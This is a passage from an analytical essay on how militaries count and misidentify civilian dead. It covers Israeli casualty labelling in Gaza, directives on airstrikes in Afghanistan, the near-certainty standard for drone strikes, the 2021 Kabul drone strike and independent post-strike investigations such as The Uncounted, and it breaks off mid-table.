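The military has a procedure that could correct this. Soldiers are supposed to photograph the bodies and collect details where possible, and intelligence staff then check whether the dead were militants. One soldier said that a military spokesperson announced his division had killed more than 200 militants, but this process later confirmed only ten as known Hamas operatives, and nobody questioned the announcement.

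Some of the other 190 may have been fighters whom Israel had never identified, and soldiers could not reach or photograph every body. But the announcement treated all the dead as confirmed militants when the military had confirmed about one in twenty.

AFP's *Israel army pushes back against media report on Gaza civilian killings* reports the military's reply that its operations in the corridor followed structured procedures and orders that the highest ranks had approved. The reply, as AFP and Middle East Eye quote it, does not address the ten confirmations.

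In 2025 a battalion spent nearly 100 days in a neighbourhood of Rafah, in southern Gaza, that the military had ordered residents to leave. Its soldiers used small commercial drones to drop grenades on people who remained or returned. +972 Magazine reviewed the battalion commander's daily reports, which listed every Palestinian killed as a terrorist. S., a soldier who coordinated the drone attacks, said they killed about one person a day. He said the dead were unarmed, apart from one person with a knife and a single encounter with armed fighters.

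The reports confirm how the battalion labelled the dead, but only S. described who they were. A person without a visible weapon can still be a scout or a fighter, though S. was certain that the people he saw were trying to go home. He also said that soldiers left the bodies, which were too far away to collect. Nobody could then have photographed the dead or searched them for documents, so the commander's label was likely to remain the only record.

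The military said that its orders prohibit shooting at uninvolved people and denied intentionally harming them. But officers could follow those orders and still kill civilians if they decided that nobody left in the area was uninvolved. An officer in northern Gaza told an Israeli journalist that after tens of thousands of people had obeyed an evacuation order, anyone who remained could no longer be considered an "uninvolved civilian".

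These labels fed into the totals. The military's Southern Command, which is responsible for Gaza, estimated in late 2024 that about 17,000 militants were dead, but its database had no list of names. One intelligence source called its figures "tall tales". Another, who had accompanied troops on the ground, said that people were "promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". He said that if he had believed the brigade, he would have concluded that it had killed 200 percent of the Hamas operatives in its area.

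The public casualty figures also fell at times, which a running total of deaths can't do. Most of the figures below come from +972 Magazine's chronology. The last is the military's claim, which Fabian reports in *IDF believes 70,000 Gazans killed in war, as claimed by Hamas* for The Times of Israel.

| Date | Militants killed | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | over 10,000 | a senior security official, by implication |
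| December 2023 | 7,860 | a military assessment for the government |
| February 2024 | 13,000, then 12,000 a week later | the military |
| August 2024 | 17,000 | the military |
| October 2024 | 14,000 "with high probability" | the military |
| January 2025 | 20,000 | the chief of staff |
| Before the October 2025 ceasefire | at least 22,000 | the military |

Some of the drops may be honest corrections, or reflect a stricter standard of proof. But according to Israel Hayom, a right-wing newspaper that +972 Magazine cites, members of a parliamentary committee examined the military's data in early 2024 and found that the military had inflated the number of dead militants to show two civilian deaths for each militant.

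### A list with names

The Military Intelligence Directorate kept a database of named people. In May 2025 it held 47,653 Palestinians whom the directorate considered active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. People familiar with the database said the names came from the groups' internal documents, which Israeli forces had captured. The directorate listed 7,330 of these people as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, 8,900 in all. Staff linked each death listed as certain to a specific piece of intelligence.

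The Gaza Health Ministry had counted 53,000 deaths in total at the time. If that count includes every militant on the list, 17 percent of the dead were named militants and 83 percent were not. Counting only the militants whose deaths were listed as certain changes the shares to 14 and 86 percent.

The 83 percent is not the share of civilians, though, because the list leaves out some fighters. The people who described it to +972 Magazine said it omits militants whom Israel killed but could not identify, for example under a collapsed building, and Gazans who fought without formally belonging to either group. In the Israel Hayom article *How 3 outlets distorted Gaza casualty data*, Mohr (2025) adds members of smaller armed groups, such as the Salah al-Din Brigades, and men who joined during the war and died before Israel obtained a document that named them. This last group could be large, since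 American intelligence estimated that Hamas recruited 15,000 people during the war.

Mohr takes these arguments from Salo Aizenberg of HonestReporting, a group that criticises media coverage of Israel. The arguments are mostly right. The 83 percent figure in effect includes every unidentified man as a civilian, which is the opposite of labelling him EKIA. +972 Magazine's headline claim that "at least" 83 percent of the dead were civilians is too strong, because its own sources expected the true number of dead militants to be higher.

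Two of Mohr's objections are weaker. He objects that the list omits Hamas's political wing, but a mayor or a minister is normally a civilian under the ICRC's guidance. Mohr answers that the political wing instructs the military wing, which might make some senior leaders lawful targets but hardly everyone in it. He also argues that natural deaths and killings by Hamas inflated the ministry's total. The military has since accepted the total as broadly accurate, although it is still reviewing how many of those people died as a direct result of the fighting.

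Correcting some possible errors would raise the civilian share. Middle East Eye suggests that intelligence officials may have counted police officers or administrators as militants. The ministry's total may also be too low. L'Orient Today reports research that put violent deaths at about 75,200 by January 2025, well above the official count.

Israel's public claims can be right only if the list left out many dead militants. Two civilian deaths for every militant would mean about 17,700 dead militants out of 53,000 deaths, so the list would have had to miss almost as many as it contained. Even a gap that large is hard to rule out in a war with many unidentified bodies and new recruits. The one-to-one ratio that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu put forward in 2024 would require 26,500 dead militants, three times the number on the list.

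The ages and sexes of the dead provide a second test. L'Orient Today reports that 56 percent of those on the ministry's list in July 2025 were women, children or people over 60. The other 44 percent were men between 18 and 60, which would be about 23,000 men if applied to the May total. If 8,900 of them were militants, around 14,000 were not, and an officer who counted every man of that age as an enemy would have miscounted all 14,000. Even if the 8,900 were only half of the militants killed, more than 5,000 civilian men would have been counted as enemies.

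In June 2025 an Israeli think tank, citing military sources, put the number of dead militants at 23,000. Taken at face value, this would mean that almost every man aged 18 to 60 on the ministry's list of the dead was a fighter. The comparison is rough, because some fighters are under 18 and others may be under rubble and missing from the list. It also doesn't prove that the military counted all dead men of that age as militants, though doing so would have produced about the same number.

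The database could also help measure the errors of targeting software. If its names really come from captured documents, they are largely independent of the phone data behind Lavender's scores. The military could check how many of the people it bombed on Lavender's recommendation appear in the documents. A missing name would not prove that a man was a civilian, but a high proportion of missing names would be a strong warning of mistaken targeting. There is no public sign that anyone has done this.

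At the end of July 2025, the military told +972 Magazine that counting dead militants was a complex intelligence process that drew on many sources, and it did not dispute the investigation's figures. Three weeks later, when the Guardian asked about the same data, the military wanted to "rephrase" its answer and said that the figures were incorrect and did not match the data in its systems. Mohr quotes a version of this second reply in which the military also said that the claims reflect "a lack of military understanding". The military gave no alternative figures in either reply. It confirmed that the database exists, but a spokesperson did not immediately explain why the two answers differed.

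An earlier leak is hard to reconcile with the database. Israel Hayom (2024) reported in September that the military had conclusively identified 10,000 of the 17,000 militants it believed it had killed. Eight months later, after many more deaths, the database listed only 7,330 deaths as certain. The newspaper's source may have used a looser standard, or staff may have removed names after rechecking them.

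### Figures since the ceasefire

In January 2026 a senior Israeli military official told reporters that the military believed about 70,000 Palestinians had died in the war, close to the Health Ministry's figure. Fabian reports that the official said the breakdown between civilians and militants was still under review. ABC57's *Israeli military reportedly acknowledges 70,000 killed in Gaza* notes that the military has never publicly acknowledged a total.

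The military's own claim to have killed at least 22,000 militants implies that about two-thirds of the 70,000 dead were not militants. The remaining dispute is over whether civilians were two-thirds of the dead or more than four-fifths, which depends mainly on how each side classifies unidentified men.

Deaths have continued since the ceasefire of October 2025. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF killed over 400 Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad terrorists since October* reported that the military had killed at least 420 militants between the ceasefire and July 2026, and compared this with UN estimates of about 1,000 deaths. The newspaper concluded that civilians were probably less than half of those killed by Israel, because Hamas had killed "dozens or more" of the 1,000. On these figures, Hamas would have to have killed more than 160 for that to be true. For the war itself, the newspaper estimated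 that civilians were at least 60 percent of the dead in 2023 and 2024, and a substantially larger share from January 2025 until the ceasefire. It also noted that neither the government nor the military had published comprehensive figures.

The Health Ministry's count has kept rising. By 26 November 2026 it had reached 1,705 deaths since the ceasefire (Anadolu, *19 Palestinians dead, 48 injured in Israeli attacks on Gaza despite ceasefire*). Two days later the total for the whole war was 74,790 (Qatar News Agency, *Death Toll from Israeli Aggression Against Gaza Rises to 74,790*, 2026). The ministry does not separate civilians from fighters, so its figures cannot settle the dispute either.

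The military can publish evidence about individuals when it wants to. Ben Kimon's *IDF names 170 slain Gaza ‘journalists’ it says served in Hamas* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the military launched a public database of 170 dead journalists it describes as militants, with their names, roles and evidence. Their families and employers can now dispute each entry, which they cannot do with a total of 22,000.

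## Rules that made forces gather more evidence before striking

NATO's headquarters in Afghanistan had no reliable count of the civilians its own troops killed until 2009, the eighth year of the war, when it set up reporting procedures and a staff to run them. That summer, its commander began to restrict airstrikes. Larry Lewis studied what followed for the Center for Naval Analyses (now CNA), a US research organisation. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), which Lewis wrote for the Pentagon's Joint Staff, draws on four years of this work.

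Lewis found that misidentification was the main cause of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. Troops attacked civilians they had mistaken for the enemy more often than they killed bystanders while bombing a fighter. In *Rethinking the Drone War*, Lewis and Vavrichek (2016) describe men who were killed while digging drainage ditches because they seemed to be burying bombs, and others whose farming tools looked like rifles. The US military had put far more effort into reducing harm to bystanders than into preventing these mistakes.

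A limit on bombing can save lives without helping anyone tell civilians from fighters. The rules below should therefore be judged both on whether they reduced deaths and on whether they made forces find out more about their targets.

### Three directives in Afghanistan

Lewis lists several earlier attempts that failed, including a 2005 set of rules called the "Karzai 12", after the Afghan president, and a 2007 directive that the command rewrote a year later. In May 2009, American airstrikes at Bala Balouk killed many civilians and made the problem impossible to ignore.

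General Stanley McChrystal took over the NATO-led International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) soon afterwards and issued a new directive in July. The ICRC's *Tactical Directive on the Employment of Force* reproduces the public parts. McChrystal told commanders to weigh the gain from an airstrike against the long-term damage from killing civilians, and allowed them to bomb residential compounds only under narrow conditions, which remain classified. In an example from the U.S. Air Force's *Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians*, troops could break contact and wait if Taliban fighters took cover in a compound. Waiting might show the troops who else was inside, but the public text did not require them to find out.

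His successor, General David Petraeus, did require it. Under his August 2010 directive, "the commander approving the strike must determine that no civilians are present" (ISAF, 2010). A commander who couldn't assess the risk had to find out more or call off the strike, except in two classified situations where troops were in danger. He also couldn't assume that a building was empty because it looked like a ruin or had been bombed before. By contrast, the officers who bombed homes in Gaza relied on software's guess at how many people were inside.

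In November 2011, General John Allen went further by telling troops to presume that "every Afghan is a civilian until otherwise apparent", and to presume the same of every compound (ISAF, 2011). This presumption resembles article 50(1) of the Geneva protocol, and Allen's directive was the first of the three to deal openly with misidentification. He also ordered troops to investigate every allegation of civilian casualties and to inspect the site of any strike that might have killed or injured someone, unless going there would put them at greater risk.

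All three generals left soldiers free to defend themselves, as any commander would have had to, but this was a large exception. Lewis found that misidentification often happened in self-defence, when troops thought they saw hostile intent. The strike on the convoy in Uruzgan came seven months after McChrystal's directive, and the crew had spent the morning collecting grounds for self-defence.

Lewis had more practical suggestions for these cases, each of which gives the person deciding some new evidence. A sniper's scope can show whether a man is carrying a rifle or a long-handled tool, and a warning flare gives soldiers a few more seconds to see how he reacts. Afghan soldiers were better at recognising behaviour that was normal locally, and operations with them tended to cause fewer civilian casualties.

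### What happened to civilian deaths

The United Nations mission in Afghanistan, UNAMA, counted deaths independently of the military. *Citing rising death toll, UN urges better protection of Afghan civilians* (UNAMA, 2011) compares 2010 with 2009, and an earlier UNAMA statement gives the number killed from the air in 2009. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the percentages in these two documents.

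| Civilians killed by pro-government forces | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| In air attacks | 359 | 171 |
| In other ways | about 230 | 269 |
| Total | about 590 | 440 |

Deaths from air attacks halved in a year when these forces used aircraft considerably more. Deaths from other causes rose slightly, so the whole improvement came from the kind of attack that the directives restricted most, which is good evidence that the restrictions worked. Other deaths may have risen because troops replaced some airstrikes with raids and gunfire, or just because more troops were fighting, since McChrystal had asked for another 40,000.

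Felter and Shapiro (2017), in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*, adjust for the amount of fighting by dividing civilian casualties by combat incidents. ISAF killed or wounded about 4 civilians per 100 incidents before the directive and 2 afterwards. Insurgents caused about 15 per 100 throughout. If the fighting had simply moved away from villages, the insurgents' rate should have fallen too.

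But the wording of the directive can't fully explain the drop in ISAF's figure, which began in late May 2009, about five weeks before McChrystal issued the directive. Felter and Shapiro credit the emphasis that commanders were already putting on civilian casualties. The outcry over Bala Balouk may also have made troops more careful before anyone changed a rule.

The later figures are harder to interpret. In a 2016 article that the ICRC reprints, Petraeus and Christopher Kolenda write that civilian casualties caused by ISAF fell by 41 percent from 2010 to 2012. The UN reported a similar fall in casualties from air operations between 2011 and 2012, but it linked the overall drop in civilian deaths in 2012 partly to less ground fighting and fewer airstrikes. It still counted 126 civilian deaths from air operations that year, including 51 children, and asked for a continuous review of targeting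 criteria.

The United States later loosened its rules for airstrikes in Afghanistan, which gives a rough test of the opposite change. A study by Neta Crawford of Brown University's Costs of War Project found that the number of civilians killed each year in American and coalition airstrikes rose by 330 percent between 2016 and 2019, according to AFP. The US military called the study "one-sided". The United States was also attacking the Taliban more often and had fewer soldiers on the ground, so the looser rules were probably only part of the cause.

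None of these counts separates bystanders from people whom troops mistook for fighters. Misidentification caused most of the incidents, so halving casualties would have been difficult without reducing misidentification. But this is an inference, and the fall in air deaths could also reflect fewer bombs on houses where troops had correctly identified the fighters.

### What restraint cost the soldiers

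Many soldiers believed the rules put them in danger. An Army Ranger officer told Felter and Shapiro about a platoon that came under fire from a two-storey compound. One Ranger was seriously wounded, and the walls were too thick for the platoon's own weapons. The men asked a helicopter to fire a missile, but their superiors refused and told them to withdraw. When Petraeus took command, he found that some officers had been adding their own restrictions, and he forbade the practice.

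Lewis concluded that the measures did not appear to hinder missions or increase friendly casualties. Petraeus and Kolenda report that American losses in ground engagements fell by 22 percent between 2010 and 2012. War on the Rocks' *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns* finds that the fatality rate in such engagements was 7 percent lower in 2012 than in 2006, before the first directive. Ground engagements are a sensible place to look for harm from the rules, because that is where soldiers would most need the airstrikes they could not have. Petraeus is not a neutral judge of his own campaign, and the rate might have fallen further without the rules. But the figures do not support the claim that restraint caused a large increase in American deaths.

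There is also evidence that killing civilians made the war harder to fight. Felter and Shapiro report that in Iraq, a typical incident in which coalition forces killed civilians led to about two more insurgent attacks in the district over the next two weeks, and 1.6 fewer tips from the public in the province over the next week. In Afghanistan, attacks on coalition troops stayed higher for 14 weeks after such incidents. The loss of tips matters for targeting because a tip from a neighbour is independent evidence of who someone is, which could help an army avoid killing the wrong people.

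Felter and Shapiro acknowledge that restraint also protected the Taliban, and think this probably contributed to the overall rise in civilian deaths. UNAMA attributed 2,080 deaths to insurgents and other anti-government groups in 2010, 28 percent more than in 2009. But suicide attacks and homemade bombs caused 1,141 of these deaths, and another 462 were assassinations. Airstrikes on residential compounds would have directly prevented few of these deaths, though the strikes might have killed some of the people responsible.

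British general Nick Carter proposed a medal for soldiers who showed restraint. It would have given them some credit for strikes they did not carry out, but the idea never gained enough support.

### Drones and manned aircraft

In May 2010, McChrystal responded to the Uruzgan strike by reprimanding four officers, admonishing two junior ones and asking the Air Force to write guidance for drone crews. His command, U.S. Forces Afghanistan, also announced training in how to identify combatants, standard terms for use under stress, and a team to test command posts in the field. The standard terms should at least have stopped a "child" from becoming an "adolescent" and then a possible fighter as a report was passed along.

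Lewis's best-known study used data from mid-2010 to mid-2011, when drone strikes were increasing sharply, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and civilian casualties in Afghanistan* (2013). The study found that each drone engagement was "an order of magnitude more likely" to harm civilians than one by manned aircraft, according to a passage quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder*. If one attack in 100 by manned aircraft had hurt civilians, for example, about one drone attack in ten would have. Drone strikes that did harm civilians harmed about as many people as similar incidents with manned aircraft.

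This surprised people who thought drones allowed more careful strikes, since a crew can watch a target for hours before firing. Lewis and Vavrichek argue that the aircraft matters less than the planning, training and rules behind the decision. The Uruzgan crew watched the convoy for more than three hours and grew more confident in its mistake.

The study is classified and only its executive summary is available, according to Just Security, so outsiders can't check whether drones and manned aircraft flew comparable missions. Some of the tenfold difference could come from the kinds of target each attacked. Without a figure for the year before the Uruzgan reforms, it is also unclear whether they helped. In the year after them, drone attacks still did much worse than attacks by manned aircraft.

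### Near certainty in Pakistan and Yemen

The directives did not cover CIA strikes in Pakistan or American strikes in Yemen. In a May 2013 speech, President Obama announced that before any strike outside active war zones, "there must be near-certainty that no civilians will be killed or injured". The policy behind the speech also required near certainty that the intended target was present, so on paper it covered both identification and harm to bystanders.

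The effect is easier to judge from the share of strikes that killed a civilian than from total deaths, because halving the number of strikes would roughly halve civilian deaths even if the CIA took no more care over each one. Lewis and Vavrichek calculated this share from two independent counts, by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and the New America Foundation. In the New America Foundation's count, they treated people of unknown status as civilians, which raised civilian deaths for the whole period from 258 to 456.

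| Strikes in Pakistan that killed civilians | Bureau of Investigative Journalism | New America Foundation, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2008 | 64% | 70% |
| 2008–2009 | 34% | 32% |
| 2010–2013 | about 13% | about 14% |

The largest improvements came years before Obama's speech. The share fell while the number of strikes was rising to its peak in 2010, so the improvement was not simply a result of the CIA striking less. By 2013 the share was below 10 percent in both counts, and the rule applied for only the last seven months of that year.

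A further analysis by CNA, which extends to 2014, found that civilian casualty rates continued to fall in Pakistan in 2013 and 2014 but rose in Yemen in both years. If the new standard had been the main influence, the rates should have fallen in both countries. It may have helped in Pakistan, but the trend there was already downward. In Yemen, either it failed to change what happened before a strike or something else outweighed it.

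With so few strikes, one bad one can change a country's figures. In a year with 25, a single strike moves the share by four percentage points. In December 2013 an American drone attacked a wedding procession in Yemen and killed 12 people. Human Rights Watch concluded that some, perhaps all, were civilians. American officials said the dead were militants.

CNA also found that the success rate of operations against senior terrorist leaders fell. But in Yemen the decline ran from 2012 to 2014, so it began before the new standard. In Pakistan the rate fell in 2014, which is consistent with the standard making the CIA pass up some opportunities, though one year is weak evidence.

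The standard sets how sure officials must be, but not what evidence they need. In January 2015 a strike on an al-Qaeda compound in Pakistan killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. Obama later said that the operation had followed hundreds of hours of surveillance. It had shown no sign of hostages, but al-Qaeda had good reason to keep them out of sight. More hours of video would probably not have revealed them, but an informant in the compound might have.

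### Looser, tighter and looser again

In 2017 President Trump exempted parts of Yemen and Somalia from Obama's rules, then replaced those rules with separate ones for each country. In some places the new rules gave civilian men less protection than women and children.

In October 2022, President Biden again required near certainty that the target was correctly identified and that no civilians would be harmed. He also required the president's approval before the military could add a person to the list of targets. As in Afghanistan, the rules exempted self-defence. This exemption mattered a great deal in Somalia, where the military described many of its strikes as collective self-defence of Somali troops.

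The second Trump administration loosened the rules again. CBS News reported in February 2025 that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had eased the limits on airstrikes and raids and let commanders target a wider range of people. Africa Command no longer publishes its casualty assessments, so its figures can't show how the change has affected civilians in Somalia.

### Staff whose job was to doubt

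The Pentagon's most ambitious attempt to improve identification followed a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, most of them children. According to The Washington Times (2022), the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, ordered an overhaul in January 2022, and the Pentagon released its plan that August. CNA's *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large Scale Combat Operations* (2024) divides the work into four functions: building a picture of the civilians in an area, trying to reduce harm to them, assessing the harm that occurs and responding to it.

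The plan also addressed the mistake made in Uruzgan by calling for staff to challenge target identifications and for measures against confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. In Uruzgan, a screener and a military lawyer had doubts, but neither could stop the strike. Someone whose formal job was to argue that the passengers might be civilians would have had a better chance of stopping it.

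A challenger still needs independent evidence. The plan's first function may therefore have been as valuable as the challengers, because someone who has studied where people live, work and go to school can supply facts that the targeting file lacks.

The 2022 plan created a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to keep knowledge about reducing civilian casualties in one place. Lewis had asked for a permanent office of this kind in 2013, after seeing the military learn how to reduce these casualties and then fail to pass on what it had learned. Lessons from checkpoints in Iraq did not seem to reach Afghanistan, and lessons from air operations in Afghanistan did not reach the NATO forces that bombed Libya in 2011.

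In July 2023 the Pentagon also changed its law of war manual, which had rejected the presumption of civilian status. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates they are military objectives. A reviewer who has no information about a man can no longer treat that lack of information as permission to attack. But the manual doesn't specify how strong the information must be, and a high score from a program like Lavender might count. The rule would be a much better safeguard if it also required some evidence from outside the data that produced the score.

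These reforms had little time to work. In March 2025 US newspapers reported that the Pentagon was moving to close both the office in charge of the plan and the Center of Excellence. Congress had written the centre into law, so the Pentagon could not simply abolish it, but the centre could still lose its staff and influence. That September, Hegseth told generals that the United States would not fight with "stupid rules of engagement".

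According to Bloomberg, investigators in 2026 listed staffing cuts among the factors in the strike on the school in Minab. Staff who mapped schools and clinics near military sites might well have caught that mistake. But the investigators may have meant cuts among ordinary intelligence analysts, so the report does not prove that dismantling the 2022 plan led to the strike.

Hudson proposed a different kind of rule in July 2026. He borrows the "error budget" from software engineering, where a team stops releasing new versions once its service has failed too often. Under his proposal, credible evidence of grave civilian harm would force the military to stop using the targeting system involved for comparable missions until an independent review was complete. Commanders would then have a strong reason to check targets beforehand. They would also fiercely resist the rule, because it could have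 led to Maven's suspension on the first day of the war with Iran. The rule would work only if the military recognised the dead as civilians, which is far from certain when they are adult men.

### A limit of five in Gaza

The Israeli military also limited how many civilians a strike could kill. B., the officer who described the 20-second check, told Abraham that the limit was 15 for each junior target in the first week of the war, but that officers did not really count the people in a house because they could not tell who was at home. After about a week the military cut the limit to five. B. said this made attacks very hard to carry out, since a full household could exceed it. The military later raised the limit again.

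Another officer, A., remembered a limit of 20 for most of his service and a reduction only later. Their dates do not match, and neither said how many strikes there were before and after the cut. The military says it weighs expected harm against military advantage separately for each strike, so it does not accept that officers worked to a fixed limit. If B. is right, the limit of five restrained the bombing more than any check on the target's identity that the officers described.

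The lower limit did not help anyone determine whether the target was a fighter. Suppose officers have approved 1,000 men, 100 of them wrongly marked as fighters, and the limit rules out bombing 600 of their homes. If civilians and fighters live in households of similar size, officers can still bomb the homes of 360 fighters and 40 wrongly marked men. The limit spares the other 60 wrongly marked men for the moment, along with their families and the families of 540 fighters, but the list is no more accurate than before.

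Petraeus's rule also concerned the people around a target, but it required a commander to establish whether civilians were there. The Israeli limit could have had a similar effect if officers had needed to watch each house before striking it. Instead, they relied on the software's estimate of how many residents had stayed.

An analyst who discovers that a man drives a taxi can take him off the list for good. The limit of five only postponed attacks on the 60 wrongly marked men. They would still have been on the list when the military raised the limit again, and their homes would once more have fallen within it.

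## Investigations after strikes and what they corrected

Suppose a reviewer approves a strike on a taxi driver whom software has wrongly marked as a fighter. Drone video shows a dead man beside a burning car, and his phone drops off the network. The reviewer would see the same thing if the man had been a fighter. Unless somebody asks the driver's family or employer who he was, the reviewer won't discover his mistake and will probably repeat it.

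An army that wants better reviews therefore needs independent evidence after a strike as well as before it, and has to give the findings to the people who chose the target. In the best-documented cases, journalists and small organisations gathered much of that evidence.

### From a crater to a name

Investigations usually start at the site. Weapon fragments can show whose aircraft struck, and weapons or papers in the rubble may show that fighters used the building. Investigators who can't travel compare photographs of the damage with satellite images. Airwars' *Methodology* allows staff to call a location exact only if images prove that a strike hit it, even when witnesses have named a particular school or mosque.

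Next, investigators name the dead. Names and ages let other people check each entry and notice anyone counted twice.

They then match the names to records. Azmat Khan, an investigative journalist, and her colleagues at The New York Times used hospital records, death certificates and tombstones. These can show that a man existed and when he died, but rarely whether he fought. AOAV's *‘Military Age Males’ in US Drone Strikes* reports that a British project had named 732 people reportedly killed by drones in Pakistan, 607 of them adult men. To find out which of the men were fighters, an investigator needs to talk to people who knew them or obtain documents like the captured ones behind Israel's named database.

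Finally, investigators compare their result with the official finding for the same date and coordinates. If the military recorded four dead fighters at an address and the investigators have four names, both records describe the same people, and further evidence can settle whether they were fighters.

### The white Corolla in Kabul

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, attacked the airport and killed 13 US service members and more than 100 civilians. Intelligence reports warned of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. On 29 August, a white Corolla stopped at a compound that the Americans associated with ISIS-K, and they followed the car with drones for eight hours.

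General Frank McKenzie, the head of US Central Command, later listed what the team had seen, in a briefing transcribed by U.S. Central Command (2021). Men got in and out of the car with bags, unloaded jugs, and later loaded items that the team took for explosives. Analysts based this judgment about one package on its "careful handling and size", according to documents described in Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike*. When the driver backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, a man walked up to the car. The team took him for an accomplice and fired a missile two minutes after the car arrived.

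White Corollas are very common in Kabul, and people carry bags and jugs for many reasons. McKenzie's timeline describes everyone who used the car as an "adult male", the same label analysts used before the El Buur strike in Somalia. The team reported two adult males at the scene and no children.

The next day the Pentagon said it had hit an imminent ISIS-K threat and cited a significant secondary explosion, according to Rev's *Pentagon John Kirby & Hank Taylor Press Briefing Transcript August 30* (2021). Such an explosion would suggest the car had been carrying a bomb. On 1 September General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called the strike "righteous".

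Reporters then identified the driver as Zemari Ahmadi. He had worked for an American aid group since 2006, according to Democracy Now!'s *U.S. Drone Killed 10 Afghans, Including Aid Worker & 7 Kids*. According to a summary of the New York Times investigation by Schmitt and Mazzetti (2021) and their colleagues, the supposed explosives were canisters of water for his family, and he had gone to the supposed hideout to collect a co-worker's computer. Michigan Public (2021) reports that the Washington Post also challenged the official account.

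On 17 September McKenzie admitted that the strike had killed as many as ten civilians, including up to seven children. He said the fireball had most likely come from a propane tank behind the car. His investigators used some of the newspaper's material, but they had started work within 24 hours of the strike, so the correction did not come from the reporting alone. Truthout describes military documents showing that analysts had concluded within three hours of the strike that at least three children were dead. But the military could know this without realizing that it had also misidentified the driver. Milley was still defending the strike three days after it took place.

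The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the case and found no violation of the law of war. Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that he blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. He also found that the strike team had missed evidence of children at the site two minutes before the launch. According to The Intercept (2021), he said the Americans had never tracked the Corolla they were actually looking for.

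Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* recounts that Said repeatedly warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from the Kabul strike. The threat to the airport was unusual, but the crew in Uruzgan had also interpreted ordinary behaviour as hostile, and McKenzie insisted that the Kabul strike was not rushed.

The investigation was also unusually easy because the strike took place in a capital city, the driver had an American employer who could vouch for him, and seven of the ten dead named by the Center for Civilians in Conflict were children. If the missile had killed only the three men, the military might have gone on counting them as enemies.

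### A survey of 103 airstrikes in Iraq

The Kabul strike is not evidence of how often strikes go wrong, because reporters investigated it after hearing that something had gone wrong. To estimate that rate, *The Uncounted* (Khan and Gopal, 2017) had to include strikes that nobody had complained about.

They chose three places in northern Iraq that Iraqi forces had retaken from Islamic State (ISIS): the centres of two towns, Shura and Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded neighbourhood in eastern Mosul. They set out to visit every site there that aircraft had bombed during ISIS rule, 103 in all. They went from house to house, checked satellite images for damage they had missed, and left out buildings destroyed by ground fighting or demolition. At each site they interviewed witnesses and looked for bomb fragments and signs of ISIS.

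Some of the bombs had come from the Iraqi air force, so analysts from the American-led coalition were asked to compare the sites with the coalition's strike log. The analysts classed a site as a probable coalition strike if it was within 50 metres of a logged strike.

| Strikes included | Number | Strikes that killed civilians | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 metres of a logged coalition strike | 30 | 6 | at least 21 |
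| Within 600 metres | 65 | 15 | at least 54 |
| All sites, including Iraqi strikes | 103 | about one in five | 75 |

The share is about one in five in every row. The coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or one in 157. The rate in the survey is 31 times as high.

With only six strikes out of 30, chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 8 to 39 percent, but even 8 percent is 12 times the official rate. A better objection is that the survey covered only built-up areas, while the official figure covers all of Iraq, including strikes on open country, where fewer civilians live. The gap for the whole campaign may therefore have been smaller than 31 times. But the survey also left out western Mosul, where the bombing may have killed the most civilians.

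Comparing the same places avoids this problem. Khan says in Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017) that the coalition had acknowledged none of the 75 deaths, including the 21 closest to its own logged strikes.

The survey also suggests why the civilians died. In about a third of the deadly strikes, they were near an ISIS target. In about half, Khan and Gopal could find no ISIS target nearby. In one case, an informant had reported a mortar under some trees, but somebody moved it before the aircraft arrived, and the bombing killed five members of a family. In downtown Qaiyara, 19 of the 43 dead civilians were men, so an officer who counted men as enemies would have recorded only 24 civilian deaths.

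One strike outside the sample shows how the coalition reviewed a target when it had plenty of time. In September 2015 it bombed the adjoining houses of Basim Razzo and his brother in Mosul, believing they were an ISIS headquarters. A drone had filmed the houses for a total of 95 minutes over three days. Analysts saw no weapons, but noted that ISIS tended to hide them. They saw men opening a gate, which they thought fitted a headquarters. They saw no women or children outside, though women in the city rarely went out under ISIS and most of the filming took place in the afternoon heat. The strike killed Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew.

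### Whether witnesses can be trusted

Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, a former commander of the coalition, wrote in 2017 that its critics often relied on scant information from "questionable sources". This concern is reasonable, especially for reports from places an armed group still controls, where residents may be afraid to contradict the group. A family may also have reason to lie after the group has left, because admitting that a dead son belonged to ISIS could get his relatives arrested.

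Khan and Gopal did their interviews after ISIS had gone, and returned with different guides, among them a blacksmith and federal police officers, to guard against bias. They mapped houses where ISIS members had lived and obtained more than 100 sets of coordinates that informants had passed on as suspected ISIS sites. They also checked every allegation with local administrators, health officials or security forces.

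The police escorts may have made some families less willing to talk about links to ISIS. But the security forces were hunting for ISIS members and had little reason to clear a man they suspected. Khan thinks the witnesses leaned towards the government, because it had allowed them to return. Gopal adds that ISIS families had fled or were in camps, so the survey probably missed some of their dead children.

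Official records can be wrong too. The coalition logged the nearest strike to Qaiyara's water plant as 600 metres away, but it had published a video of a direct hit on the plant. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded the American air forces in the region, told Khan and Gopal that finding the truth would take both the view from the air and conversations with people on the ground.

### Grading reports from a distance

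Investigators never visit most strike sites. Airwars instead searches local news and social media for reports of civilian harm and grades each incident.

| Grade | What it means |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | One of the warring parties has accepted responsibility |
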